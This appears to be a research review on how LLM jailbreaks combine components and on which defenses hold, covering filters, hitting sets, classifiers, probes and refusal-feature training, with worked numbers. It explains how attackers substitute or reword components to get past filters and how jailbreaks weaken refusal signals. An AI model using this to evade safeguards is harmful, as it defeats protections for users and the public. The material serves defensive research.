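Part of the disagreement comes from terminology. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery subtract a model's average internal state for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones and call the result harmfulness. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues use almost the same method and call the result refusal. Since models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, this method can't separate the two.

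*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that a model's internal states at the last token of the user's request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token before the answer group by whether the model will refuse. When the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, the models normally answered "No". Pushing the internal state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction left it at "No".

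The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment of the request. The second is weaker, because pushing the model towards refusal might make it answer "No" regardless of that judgment. When a reader raised this on the forum LessWrong, the researchers replied that their refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between types of harm than refusal directions do, which again fits the idea that many inputs lead to a shared output.

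Jailbreaks can weaken a model's harmfulness signal, its refusal signal, or both. *HARC* (2026) compares how three attacks affect these signals while the model reads the prompt. A persona jailbreak weakened only the refusal signal, an automated rewriting attack weakened only the harmfulness signal, and an attack that disguises the request as code weakened both. One attack of each kind is too few to generalize about the whole category, but the differences are evidence against a single mechanism for all jailbreaks.

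The refusal signal may have several parts. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions in every model tested. Any mixture of them with positive weights controls refusal. The directions could all influence the same later step, so they may not be separate mechanisms. But a defender who monitors only one could miss a jailbreak that acts through another.

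### Components that can replace each other

Two components that act on the same pathway may substitute for each other, so that either is enough and adding the other has no further effect.

A hypothetical model refuses whenever its internal refusal signal is 5 or higher, and a plain harmful request produces a signal of 10.

| What each component does to the signal | Signal with one | Signal with both | Result |
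|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 6 | 4 | −2 | Either one is enough |
| Subtracts 3 | 7 | 4 | Only both together work |
| Blocks the same input, worth 6 | 4 | 4 | Either one is enough |
| Blocks the same input, worth 3 | 7 | 7 | Neither works, even together |

In the first two rows, the components' effects on the signal add exactly, but the components look redundant in one row and synergistic in the other. In the last two rows, the effects don't add even inside the model, because once one component has blocked the input, the other has nothing left to block. A shared pathway is consistent with all four rows, so a defender who finds one can't predict from it how a composite will behave.

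The roleplay components that Chowdhury and colleagues tested look most like the second row, because each had little effect alone and two together had much more. Several jailbreaks in the correction study look more like the first or third row, because each succeeded on most requests alone. To tell those two rows apart, researchers would need requests or models on which each component succeeds only part of the time. For example, if the plain request succeeds 1.8% of the time and adding either component raises this to 50%, using both would succeed 98.2% of the time if their effects add in log-odds, but 50% if the components substitute for each other completely.

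Researchers could also look for the difference inside the model. Two components might each shift the model's internal state by the same amount, in directions with a cosine of 0.5. If the shifts add, the two together should move the state 1.73 times as far as either alone. If the components are complete substitutes, adding the second should hardly move it further. Neither Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery nor Kirch and colleagues made this comparison, because they studied whole jailbreak types rather than adding components one at a time.

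Substitution could also explain why components transfer between models when their interactions don't. Two components might block the same input in one model and different inputs in another. Each would work alone on both models, but combining them would help only on the second. On the first, filtering out one component would leave the attacker with the other, which works just as well.

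## When blocking one component is enough

A targeted defense blocks one component wherever it appears. How much this helps depends on what the remaining components can do on their own and what the attacker can substitute for the blocked one.

Suppose an attacker combines components A and B into a composite that succeeds on 50% of harmful requests, compared with 1.8% for the plain requests. The defender then builds a filter that refuses every prompt containing A. The composite stops working, but the attacker can still send B alone or combine it with a third component. The defender should therefore judge the filter by the attacker's success rate after adapting to it.

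### Three ways in which A and B can depend on each other

| How A and B work | A and B | B alone | B and C, if C does A's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The composite needs both | 50% | 1.8% | 50% |
| Their effects add in log-odds | 50% | 11.9% | 50% |
| Either is enough | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the composite needs both components, blocking A returns the attacker to the plain rate. If either is enough, blocking A changes nothing.

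The middle row assumes that each component adds 2 to the log-odds of success. Blocking A then lowers the success rate to 11.9%, but an attacker who can retry may still succeed. Six independent tries at 11.9% give a 53% chance of at least one success, while at 1.8% it takes 39 tries to pass 50%. Blocking a component worth 2 also has less effect on a stronger composite, lowering a 98.2% success rate only to 88.1%.

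Real composites can fall between these cases. Removing any one component from the roleplay prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues tested made them less effective, but they still succeeded more than half the time, so no single component was necessary.

Epidemiologists use a similar model for diseases with several causes. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* gives an example with five sets of causes, each enough to produce the disease. Every factor in a set is needed, but removing one prevents only the cases that depend on a set containing it. One of the five sets requires a factor, E, to be absent, so removing E prevents some cases and makes others possible. This could happen with jailbreaks too, because some components weaken a composite. A filter that deletes such a component and passes on the rest of the prompt would help the attacker.

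*Assessing causality in epidemiology* calls a cause necessary if the outcome can't occur without it. Alcohol and overcrowding can contribute to tuberculosis, for example, but nobody gets it without the bacterium. Blocking one component stops all jailbreaks only if that component is necessary to all of them, not just to one well-known composite.

### What an attacker can substitute

An attacker can get around the filter by rewording A, which is usually easier, or by replacing it with a different technique. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording of widely circulated prompts. They think the underlying mechanism carries over to a new prompt. A filter that matches known wording may therefore block A only until someone rewrites it.

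A filter that recognizes the technique in any wording would force the attacker to find a replacement. In the table, a component C that has the same function as A restores the 50% success rate, even when the composite needs both parts. The composite may need only something that does what A does, rather than A itself, and tests that use only A and B can't show which is true.

### Choosing which components to block

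A defender who knows of several working composites can treat each as a set of components and look for the smallest hitting set, which is the smallest group of components that includes at least one from every composite. *Trust a Few* (2026) notes that choosing defenses to counter every attack is a problem of this kind.

Suppose the defender knows of four composites, each of which needs both of its parts: A with B, A with C, B with C, and A with D. No component appears in all four, so blocking one component can't stop them all. Blocking A stops three, and blocking B as well stops the fourth.

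Now suppose the attacker discovers E, which can replace A. Of the original four composites, only B with C doesn't use A, so E adds three new ones.

| Composite | After blocking A and B | After blocking B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | Fails | Fails |
| A with C | Fails | Fails |
| B with C | Fails | Fails |
| A with D | Fails | Fails |
| E with B (new) | Fails | Fails |
| E with C (new) | Works | Fails |
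| E with D (new) | Works | Fails |

With E added, the original two blocks no longer stop all seven composites, and neither does any other pair. Blocking B, C and D would have seemed wasteful before E appeared, when two blocks were enough, but it still works afterwards because E needs one of A's old partners. It would fail if the attacker instead found a new partner for A. The smallest hitting set therefore stops the known attacks with the fewest blocks, but it may depend heavily on the list of attacks being complete.

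The method also treats a jailbreak as either working or not, so if the components' effects add in log-odds, the defender first has to decide what success rate counts as working. If A and B are each enough alone, each is listed as a one-component jailbreak, and the defender has to block both.

#### Why the list is never complete

In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing applied the same reasoning to computer networks, where an intruder combines several steps to take over a machine. They showed that finding the fewest steps to block is equivalent to finding a smallest hitting set. That problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

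A simple shortcut is to repeatedly block the step that appears in the most attacks that still work. This requires at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times the minimum number of blocks, where d is the largest number of attacks that share a step. In the original four-composite example, d is 3, so the limit is about 1.83 times the minimum. The shortcut blocks A first, then B or C, and so uses two blocks, which is the minimum.

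The harder requirement is a full list of attacks. Jha and colleagues could produce one because they described the network formally, including which services each computer ran and which computers could connect. A program then found every route to the intruder's goal within that description. In their small example, every successful attack required the same three of the intruder's four techniques, so blocking any one of those three would have protected the target.

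No comparable description exists of how a language model responds to every possible prompt, so defenders know only the composites that someone has tried. They can still work in rounds, much as *Trust a Few* uses a verification program to find attacks on a protocol one counterexample at a time. After blocking some components, they search for a composite that still works, add it to the list and choose again which components to block. The search can miss composites, so some may still work even when it finds none.

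### Why the number of combinations matters little

The 21 optional augmentations on FAR.AI's list alone give 2^21 combinations, or about 2.1 million. Blocking one augmentation halves that number, and blocking five leaves about 3%. But the full list allows more than 100 million composites, and 3% of that is still more than 3 million.

An attacker needs only one that works, so what matters is how often the remaining composites succeed. Let r be the share of all composites that work, b the share of all composites that contain the blocked component, and w the share of working composites that contain it. The share of the remaining composites that work is then

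r × (1 − w) / (1 − b).

The total number of composites doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose 2% of composites work, half of all composites contain A, and the attacker tries composites without A at random.

| Share of working composites that contain A | Average tries before the block | Average tries after the block |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 50 | 250 |
| 100% | 50 | No composite works |

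The block removes half of the combinations in every row. In the top row, it removes the same share of working combinations as failing ones, so the attacker's search is no harder than before.

Whether blocking one component is enough also depends on how much the working composites have in common. Timm and colleagues give the example of two models that each have ten working jailbreaks. Against the first model, all ten are minor variations of a single technique, while against the second they are ten different approaches. By their cost estimate, the second model is easier to break. It is also harder to repair, because one targeted block might stop all ten variations but only one of the ten approaches.

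### The cost to legitimate users

Fiction, translation and assigned roles are common jailbreak components, but most people who use them have no harmful purpose. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English conversations that people had with ChatGPT models through a free research website, and found that 34% included a request for fiction, broadly defined to include roleplay and imagined scenarios. The share fell to 7.1% when they counted only one conversation per user, because a few people ask for fiction very often. Blocking fiction would therefore interrupt about a third of these conversations, but it would affect some users far more than others.

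The website required no account and probably attracted unusual users, so these shares don't describe ChatGPT as a whole. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations. According to a summary by United Nations University, only 0.4% of messages in that study involved games or roleplay. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one study counted conversations with any kind of fiction and the other counted messages in a much narrower category. But the gap shows how much estimates of harmless use depend on the definition and the sample.

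Averages can also hide groups who rely on a component. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, analyzed the chat histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Translation between Urdu and English stood out as a distinct use in Pakistan, although OpenAI's standard categories had grouped it under more general ones. A filter that treats translation as suspicious could seem to disrupt little legitimate use on a global average and still be a serious nuisance to users in Pakistan.

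#### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts. Fictional framing appears in 60% of the attempts and 5% of the harmless conversations. A rare encoding appears in 10% of the attempts and 0.01% of the harmless conversations. Both appear in 5% of the attempts and 0.001% of the harmless conversations. The filters detect both components perfectly.

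| What the filter blocks | Jailbreak attempts blocked | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmless conversations blocked per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 600 | 49,950 | 83 |
| The rare encoding | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Only prompts with both | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |

The filter for fictional framing stops the most attempts, but nearly 99% of the conversations it blocks are harmless, because harmless conversations outnumber attempts by 999 to 1. This detector already identifies fiction without error, so a more accurate one wouldn't help. To block no more harmless conversations than attempts, a filter has to target something about a thousand times as common in jailbreak attempts as in ordinary use.

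Blocking only the combination avoids most of the harm to legitimate users, but makes evasion easier because an attacker can replace either component and keep the other. If the composite needs both components, blocking the rare encoding alone stops it just as well and also catches the encoding in other composites.

The tradeoff gets worse if blocked attackers switch to another technique. If 80% of those who used fictional framing find one that works, the filter stops only 120 attempts while still blocking 49,950 harmless conversations, or about 416 for each attempt it stops. A defender might accept that to prevent help with a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent an offensive joke.

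Wrongful blocks can also undermine the defense. Jha and colleagues note that when harmless events frequently trigger network alarms, administrators often turn off the whole system.

The best hitting set can depend on how often its components appear in harmless conversations. In the earlier example, suppose A is fictional framing, which appears in 5% of harmless conversations, while B, C and D each appear in 0.01%. Blocking A and B affects at least 5% of harmless conversations, but blocking B, C and D affects at most 0.03%. A defender should therefore minimize the total disruption to users, even if that means blocking more components.

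### What to measure before relying on a block

A defender can test whether a component is necessary by replacing it with neutral text in every known working composite and trying the results on the model that needs protection. This ablation measures what blocking that component alone achieves if the attacker changes nothing else. If some composites still work, the defender has to block other components too. If they all fail, the component is necessary to the known composites, though possibly not to others.

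Measuring how easily attackers can replace a blocked component requires people or programs that try to defeat the block. They should know which component the filter detects, since real attackers will probably work it out, and they should be free to reword it or use other components. The test should compare how many tries they need to reach the old success rate with how many they needed before the block. Tests that only replay old jailbreaks will make almost any targeted filter look effective.

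The defender can estimate benign frequency by running the filter on ordinary traffic without blocking anything, then having people check a sample of the flagged conversations for real attacks. The count should cover users as well as conversations, with separate figures for different languages and countries. Rare components require a large sample of traffic. If a component appears in 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, a test on a few hundred harmless prompts would probably find no wrongful blocks.

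## Defenses that learn from components and defenses that ignore them

A filter that stops one kind of jailbreak can miss another entirely. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards on 100 harmful requests in three forms: plain, with a universal suffix attached, and as fluent jailbreaks. One filter blocked every prompt with the suffix and none of the fluent ones. Such a filter may rarely bother ordinary users, who have no reason to add the suffix, but an attacker can evade it by dropping the suffix.

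A defender can train on many jailbreak components and their combinations, hoping that the next jailbreak will reuse them. This should work better the more modular jailbreaks are. A defender can instead judge whether the conversation is harmful, whatever techniques the user tried. How well this works shouldn't depend on modularity, though the best-tested filters of this kind also learn from jailbreak techniques.

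### Training on combined tactics

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes a large early attempt to train a model on combinations. The researchers collected about 16,900 prompts from real chatbot logs and had GPT-4 list the tactics in each, about six per prompt. After merging near-duplicates, they had 5,688 tactics, compared with the 12 components in the pairing study and FAR.AI's 67. A language model then rewrote harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics.

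The resulting training set, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with suitable answers. Some are harmful requests, either stated plainly or rewritten with tactics. Others are harmless look-alikes of both kinds, paired with helpful answers. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on ordinary instructions plus different parts of this set.

| Safety data added | Success of new prompts made the same way | Success of jailbreaks from another collection | Success of plain harmful requests | Refusals of harmless prompts with tactics |
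|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| Plain prompts only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Prompts with tactics only | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 5.7% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts that contained tactics. Adding harmless examples nearly eliminated those refusals. It also cut the success rate of the other collection's jailbreaks from 36.7% to 14.0%, even though the added examples showed the model complying. A likely reason is that tactics now appeared in both harmful and harmless examples, so the model could no longer use them to decide whether to refuse and had to rely on the request itself. If so, training on examples built from components can teach a model to ignore those components.

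The protection was still weaker against jailbreaks that differed in style from the training set. Jailbreaks from the other collection succeeded about eight times as often as new prompts made the same way as the training prompts. The researchers also fixed these test prompts in advance, so no attacker adapted to the trained model.

### Rapid response

Any training set will miss some future jailbreaks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes accepting that some attacks will succeed and learning from them quickly.

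1. Find at least one successful jailbreak of a new type.
2. Have a language model write up to 1,000 variants of it, aimed at different harmful requests.
3. Train a filter on the variants and on ordinary prompts, then put it in front of the model.

They tried this with six types of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two small open models. Given one example of each type, the best filter, itself a small language model, reduced the success rate by an average of 99.6% on new jailbreaks of the same types and by 93.6% on altered versions. A simpler defense that blocked prompts matching certain text patterns also worked well on the original types but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones.

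Varied training examples made the filter much more effective. When the researchers repeated each original example instead of generating variants, the average attack success rate across both tests was 12%. With the full set of variants, it was about 1.3%, even though the training sets were the same size. The filter evidently learned more from the variants than it could from a single wording of each prompt.

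The best filter caused few additional refusals of harmless prompts, but the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection of conversations. Peng and colleagues suspect that this helped keep refusals low, so the filter might wrongly refuse more prompts from other users.

Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first successful attacks. That may be acceptable when each failure does little damage, but not when a single answer could cause serious harm. The training loop is another possible weak point. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies attackers who tamper with the examples the filter learns from.

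### The held-out-combination test

A defense that blocks new jailbreaks may have learned any of several things. The table shows how idealized defenses would respond to four kinds of test prompt.

| What the defense has learned | Known pair of components, new wording | New pair of known components | Components absent from training | Harmless prompt with known components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of its examples | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
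| Particular pairs of components | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Blocks if it contains a known pair |
| Individual components | Blocks | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| Harmful requests | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |

Most tests use only prompts like those in the first column, so they can't distinguish the last three rows. A held-out-combination test adds prompts like those in the second column. Ten components form 45 pairs, so a researcher could train on 36 and hold out nine, while keeping every component in training. If the held-out pairs succeed much more often than the trained pairs, the defense has learned particular pairs or wordings. Running the test five times, with a different nine pairs held out each time, would hold out every pair once.

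The researcher should first run all the pairs on the undefended model. Most composites in the pairing study did worse than their better component, and blocking a prompt that never worked isn't evidence that a defense works. The training and test prompts should also target different requests and come from different writers. Otherwise, a defense might just recognize the requests or the style of the language model that wrote both sets.

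Even a defense that passes may have learned only some of the components. If it recognizes A but not B, it will still block the new combination of A and B. To find out which components it recognizes, the researcher could pair each one with a component that never appeared in training.

The WildJailbreak results come close to this test by accident. The 5,688 tactics form about 16 million pairs. The model trained on all four types of data had 100,000 training prompts with tactics, half of them harmless. With up to seven tactics each, these prompts contain at most 2.1 million pairs, or about 13% of the total. If the researchers' program drew evenly from all the tactics, most pairs in the test prompts were new to the model. Since only 1.7% of those prompts succeeded, the model would have learned more than particular pairs. But the same language models wrote the training and test prompts, and the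 results don't separate new pairs from familiar ones.

The rapid response experiment also included some new combinations. In three of the six altered types, the researchers added another component, such as an encoding, to the original jailbreak. The filter could have blocked these by recognizing the original component alone. That would still be useful, because attackers would gain little by adding a component to a known jailbreak, but the experiment doesn't show that the filter can handle new pairs in general.

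### Classifiers that judge the content

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained classifiers to recognize dangerous content. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate requests and answers for each kind. A program then translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples using known jailbreak techniques and combinations of them. The label depended on the content, so the classifiers learned to give an example the same label with or without the disguise. One classifier read the user's prompt, and another read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

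The researchers offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people made serious attempts, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. No submitted jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The most successful jailbreaks mostly reworded the questions to sound harmless or drew out very long answers, which the automated grader tended to score highly.

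This first system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for real use. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It required 23.7% more computation. The red-teamers hadn't attacked this version, but in an automated test it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without the classifiers.

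The automated test included 5,681 attempts built from components that the researchers had left out when disguising the training examples. This corresponds to the third column of the table, so the result is good evidence that the classifiers had learned something about harmful content. It isn't conclusive, because their method also uses jailbreaks that a language model writes from descriptions of known techniques, and some of the supposedly new components may have entered the training data that way.

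Components were still useful for training the classifiers, which generally became more robust when the researchers disguised the examples in more ways. A list of components can therefore help a defender by supplying varied disguises for training, even if the components' effects aren't additive.

#### Reading the whole exchange

When the prompt and the answer had separate classifiers, an attacker could combine two components that each defeated one of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes attacks that hid the request from one classifier and disguised the answer from the other. Two of the attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. Zhu and colleagues found that these losses shrink as models improve, so defenders can't rely on them.

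Cunningham and colleagues closed the gap with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers. They then reduced the compute by screening every exchange with a lightweight detector and passing only suspicious ones to a better detector. In the final system, the lightweight detector is a probe, which uses the model's internal state and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

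The next table compares four systems under attack by human red-teamers. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost relative to the old system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
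| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation, which is a very large saving. The evidence that it is harder to break is weaker, because serious jailbreaks were rare. If the final system were no better than the oldest, a difference at least this favorable would occur by chance about one time in seven. The researchers also changed the questions and the reward scheme between some of the tests, and the systems protected different models.

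The improvement in wrongful refusals is smaller than it appears in the paper's headline comparison, which is between the new rate of 0.05% and the 0.38% from 2025. In the paper's table, the old system's rate is 0.073%. Wrongful refusals are rare either way. A service with a million conversations a day would wrongly refuse about 500 at the new rate, while the imaginary filter for fictional framing blocked 49,950 harmless ones. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the classifiers cover far fewer kinds of harm than that filter would.

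Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. They had also found none for the system with a small and a larger classifier, but experts outside the reward program later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. A reward program that finds no such jailbreak therefore gives only limited assurance against more determined attackers.

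An exchange classifier also has to recognize the harm in the conversation it reads. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, study attackers who split a dangerous task into many harmless-looking questions and ask them separately. A defender would have to track users over time to detect this, whether or not the questions contained any jailbreak components.

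### Monitoring the model's internal state

The probe in Anthropic's final system calculates a score for each token as the model reads and writes:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b).

Here, a is the token's state at every layer, w and b are learned during training, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores over recent tokens, so a single odd word won't trigger a refusal. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes these states.

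Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a classifier built by training a small language model for the task. The probe and this classifier disagreed more than two classifiers did, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often, and the attacks were recorded beforehand, so nobody was trying to fool the probe.

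Other probes have done much worse. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested a probe in the middle layers of two models.

| Share blocked by the middle-layer probe | Plain requests | Requests with a universal suffix | Fluent jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Second model | 94% | 93% | 49% |

On the first model, the probe missed every fluent jailbreak, but a test with plain requests would have made it look strong. A defense that reads the model's internal state can still depend on the components in a prompt, because those components can change that state. In the roleplay experiment, for example, the difference between harmful and harmless requests remained strong at the request but faded just before the answer. A probe's success may therefore depend on where it reads the state and on which jailbreaks are in its training data.

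### Training for the loss of the refusal signal

Developers can train a model to refuse without its refusal signal, instead of watching for that signal to weaken. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, ReFAT, based on the finding that many jailbreaks move a model's internal state away from refusal.

1. At each layer, calculate the refusal direction, r, from harmful and harmless requests. Yu and colleagues call it the refusal feature.
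2. On some of the harmful training requests, remove this feature from every state h by replacing h with h − (h · r̂)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway, and to answer harmless ones normally.
4. Recalculate r every four training steps, since training changes the model's states.

The removal happens only during training. The training imitates what a successful jailbreak does inside the model, so developers don't need examples of jailbreaks or a list of components.

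Yu and colleagues tested the method against three automated search attacks and one set of human-written templates. The table shows the average success rate across the four attacks.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.6% | 16.5% | 7.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.9% | 41.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 34.8% | 26.5% | 9.2% |

ReFAT and ordinary refusal training used the same requests, so the difference comes from removing the refusal feature. A rival method, which searches for the most damaging small change to each input, left average attack success rates of 9.2%, 27.0% and 12.0%. ReFAT's main advantage over this method is that it needs roughly a tenth of the computation.

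On 100 harmless requests that look risky, ReFAT raised Llama's compliance from 97.2% to 97.6%. It lowered Mistral's from 92.4% to 88.4% and Gemma's from 89.2% to 88.7%. These figures may be too favorable, because the training data included 150 requests from the same collection.

The method assumes that jailbreaks work mainly by weakening this one feature, but the evidence on several refusal directions suggests that some may work in other ways. The jailbreaks that still worked on Llama often got it to use another language or slang. The researchers had calculated the feature from standard English requests, and they suggest using more varied ones. *Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a similar weakness in defenses that adjust a model's internal state during use, which fail on attacks unlike their training examples. It proposes training on simulated jailbroken states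 instead.

### Combining defenses in layers

Timm and colleagues advise developers to test combinations of jailbreak techniques as well as individual ones, and to use several layers of defense. They recommend independent filters for prompts and answers, along with monitors for the model's written reasoning and internal state. They compare this layered approach to designing a plane to land safely after one engine fails.

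The benefit of layering defenses depends on whether they miss the same attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an attack's chance of getting past every layer is the product of its chances of getting past each one, but only if the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%. If all three miss the same attacks, they still miss 10%.

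Average miss rates can therefore be misleading. Suppose half of all attacks use a suffix and half use fluent text. One filter catches only the suffixes, and another catches only the fluent attacks. Multiplying their 50% miss rates gives a combined rate of 25%, but together they miss nothing. Two filters that both catch only suffixes would also give 25%, but together they would miss 50%, and 100% once attackers switched to fluent text. A defender should measure how often the layers fail together for each type of attack, because attackers will choose the type that works.

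Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added on a sample of their red-teamers' prompts. About 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% after the researchers added the prompt classifier, and 0.5% after they also added the answer classifier. So the answer classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the other defenses. However, these red-teamers faced the complete system and may have attacked differently if only one layer had been present.

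An attacker who can tell which layer responded can also defeat the layers one at a time. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tests a defense that marks the user's text as data rather than instructions, then has the model review its own answer in a separate context. The researchers attack it with fixed prompts, with a program that adapts to the model's replies, and with a version of that program that is told only that each attempt failed. Comparing the two adaptive attacks could help measure how much an attacker gains from seeing the replies.

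### How well current safeguards hold

In FAR.AI's 2026 tests, hundreds of composites were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defenses. This is plausible, but the tests measured each company's whole system, so they can't separate the effect of the filters from that of the model's own training. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stall.

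A model's built-in safeguards can be much weaker. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards were brittle in tests on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Companies that host their own models can add outside filters, but people who run an open model themselves can leave those filters out. Protection for open models therefore depends much more on training methods such as ReFAT.

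FAR.AI also says in its launch statement that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defense. One defense for each class may not be enough, however, because a filter that recognizes a technique in its usual form may miss it inside a composite. Timm and colleagues recommend testing combinations for this reason.

Their comparison of two versions of Grok hints at the kind of defense one developer added. Ten of the expert's composites were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The composites used the same techniques in every domain, so a filter that blocked particular components should have reduced success in all of them. The improvement was confined to biology, which suggests a defense that evaluates content.
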